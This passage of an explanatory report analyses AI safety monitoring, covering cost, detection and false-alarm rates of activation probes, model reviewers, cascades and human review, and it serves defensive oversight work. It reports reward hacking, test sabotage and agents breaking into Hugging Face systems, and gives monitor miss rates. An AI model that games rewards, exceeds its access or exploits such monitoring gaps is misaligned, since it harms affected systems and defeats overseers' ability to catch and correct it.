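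The evidence for lower overhead is stronger than the evidence for better detection. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a trial that ran alongside the live service for a month, on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If nearly all of that traffic was harmless, about one harmless request in 2,000 set off the system.

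### Probes at other developers

Probes do less well on vaguer targets. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Their probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and used about a millionth of the compute of language-model monitors. With false alarms limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model detected 55%. Neither would be acceptable for blocking users automatically.

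At false alarm rates of 20% to 40%, the probes detected far more. An operator can accept such rates in a first layer, where a false alarm only triggers a second review, but escalating 20% of traffic to the worked example's reviewer would use 8% as much compute as generation. McKenzie and colleagues instead escalated the conversations with the most uncertain probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores. For a given amount of compute, this did better than the probe or the language model alone. The probe's training data came from GPT-4o, and adding as few as 32 examples from the deployment setting noticeably improved the probe. An operator may therefore gain more from labeling a few dozen real cases than from using a larger reviewer.

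Google DeepMind has built probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested them on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models that a prompt had instructed to do the same job. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. These are the company's own measurements for Flash as a monitor and for the probe the team selected:

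| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| False alarms on short, legitimate security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Misses on short attack prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses on multi-turn attacks | 13.5% | 26.3% |

Both monitors raise far more false alarms on legitimate security questions than on ordinary prompts, which can make a cascade less effective. If the probe escalates mostly such questions, Flash will wrongly flag about 14% of them, rather than the 0.3% expected from a test on ordinary traffic.

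When setting thresholds, the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 10 times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a security question. Ordinary traffic was weighted heavily because attacks are rare. By this measure, a cascade of the probe and Flash did better than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The cascade did best when it sent about 8% of cases to Flash, and sending more eventually made the results worse. The error bars were wide, so the saving is much more certain than the improvement.

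Like Hajihashemi and Shen, Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, so only prompts with scores between them reach the language model. This saves compute on obvious attacks, but the language model cannot correct the probe's most confident false alarms.

The cost of building a probe can also matter. Training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the stored activity no longer fit in the chips' memory. Better-designed probes trained only on short prompts had weighted errors of 2.5% to 2.6%, compared with 2.4% for the probe trained on long ones. Google drew on these findings for the probes it now runs on public versions of Gemini.

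Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models' internal workings, uses probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. To find an internal signal for this behavior, the company compared a model's average activity on simple synthetic examples of code with and without cheating (*Models know when they’re reward hacking*, 2026). Goodfire reports that the probes catch cases missed by language models that read the agent's reasoning, and that they use little enough compute to run during training. The company calls using a second language model as a judge "prohibitively expensive". That is a reasonable objection to judging every run, but a cascade uses the judge only on runs that a probe has escalated.

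### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one output in 100,000 is bad and a monitor flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, as the worked cascade does if its layers err independently. Ten million outputs then include 100 bad ones, and the monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all 100 bad outputs, it raises about 100 false alarms for each true one. At the cascade's detection rate of 85.5%, it raises about 117.

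Better detection can't change this much, because there are only 100 bad outputs to catch. The false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001%, or one harmless output in 100,000, for even half of the alarms to be true. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% is half the false alarm rate in the example, but at the same base rate it would still mean at least 50 false alarms for each true one.

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three tests of agents. When misbehavior is this common, nearly every alarm from a monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate would be true, and the difficulty would be deciding how to handle so many real cases.

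A detector that catches almost all misbehavior can still raise more false alarms than true ones. OpenTools' news summary *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a test in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking in agent logs, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If the odds of reward hacking were a hundred times lower and the auditor's error rates stayed the same, there would be 150 false alarms for each real catch.

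### Human review as the limit

In this example, a service produces those ten million outputs every day, and a person takes ten minutes to review an alarm. The table adds an investigative agent as a third layer. The agent uses ten times as much compute as generating the output did, clears 95% of the false alarms it sees and keeps 95% of the true ones.

| Layers | Compute overhead | Bad outputs flagged, of 100 | False alarms per true one | Reviewers needed, 8 hours a day |
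|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0.1% | 95 | 5,262 | 10,417 |
| Reviewer alone | 40% | 90 | 2,222 | 4,168 |
| Probe and model reviewer | 2.1% | 85.5 | 117 | 210 |
| Probe, model reviewer and agent | 3.1% | 81 | 6 | 12 |

The agent is expensive to run, but it runs on only 0.1% of traffic, so it adds just 1% to the overhead. It cuts the number of people needed from 210 to 12. If generating an output costs one cent and a human reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, the probe and the model reviewer use $2,100 of compute a day, while the people who check their alarms cost about $101,000, slightly more than generating all the outputs. Adding the agent costs $1,000 a day and saves about $95,000 in human reviewers' time. It also misses about four more bad outputs a day, so it is worth adding unless each of those does more than about $22,000 of harm.

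Most operators can't hire 210 reviewers at any price. With a team that can handle 500 alarms a day, the probe and the model reviewer still flag 85.5 bad outputs, but the team gets to only about 5% of the alarms. If it picks them at random, it finds four of the bad outputs. With the agent, the same team gets to 86% of the alarms and finds 70. A more sensitive probe would hardly help, and it might do harm by adding to the queue. The operator should use any extra compute to sort the alarms, or raise the threshold until the team can keep up.

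A deadline such as OpenAI's 30 minutes makes this harder, because alarms don't arrive evenly. Suppose a team receives two alarms per half hour on average and can clear three. If the alarms arrive at random, the team will receive more than three in about one of every seven half hours. To meet the deadline, it must either keep staff in reserve or pause activities that are probably harmless.

Some cases also take far longer than ten minutes. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files on a message board. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read them, or about $300 per transcript if all the money went on transcripts.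 Its investigators were still unsure how far they could trust the AI's findings. An investigation this thorough is affordable for one serious incident but not for 10,000 alarms a day.

People cannot read every transcript. Goodfire cites an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million of them. At five minutes each, one person would need about 20,000 working years to read them all.

Human time also limits how well an operator can measure what the monitors miss. In the example, the probe and the model reviewer miss about 14.5 of the day's 100 bad outputs, which are among nearly ten million outputs that raised no alarm. A random audit would have to check about 690,000 of those to find one miss, which would take 115,000 hours at ten minutes each. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the share of misbehavior that an earlier monitor for its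 coding agents missed in open-ended real traffic, although the monitor had performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code. Developers therefore estimate detection rates mostly from attacks and incidents they already know about, while false alarm rates come from real traffic and are much easier to measure.
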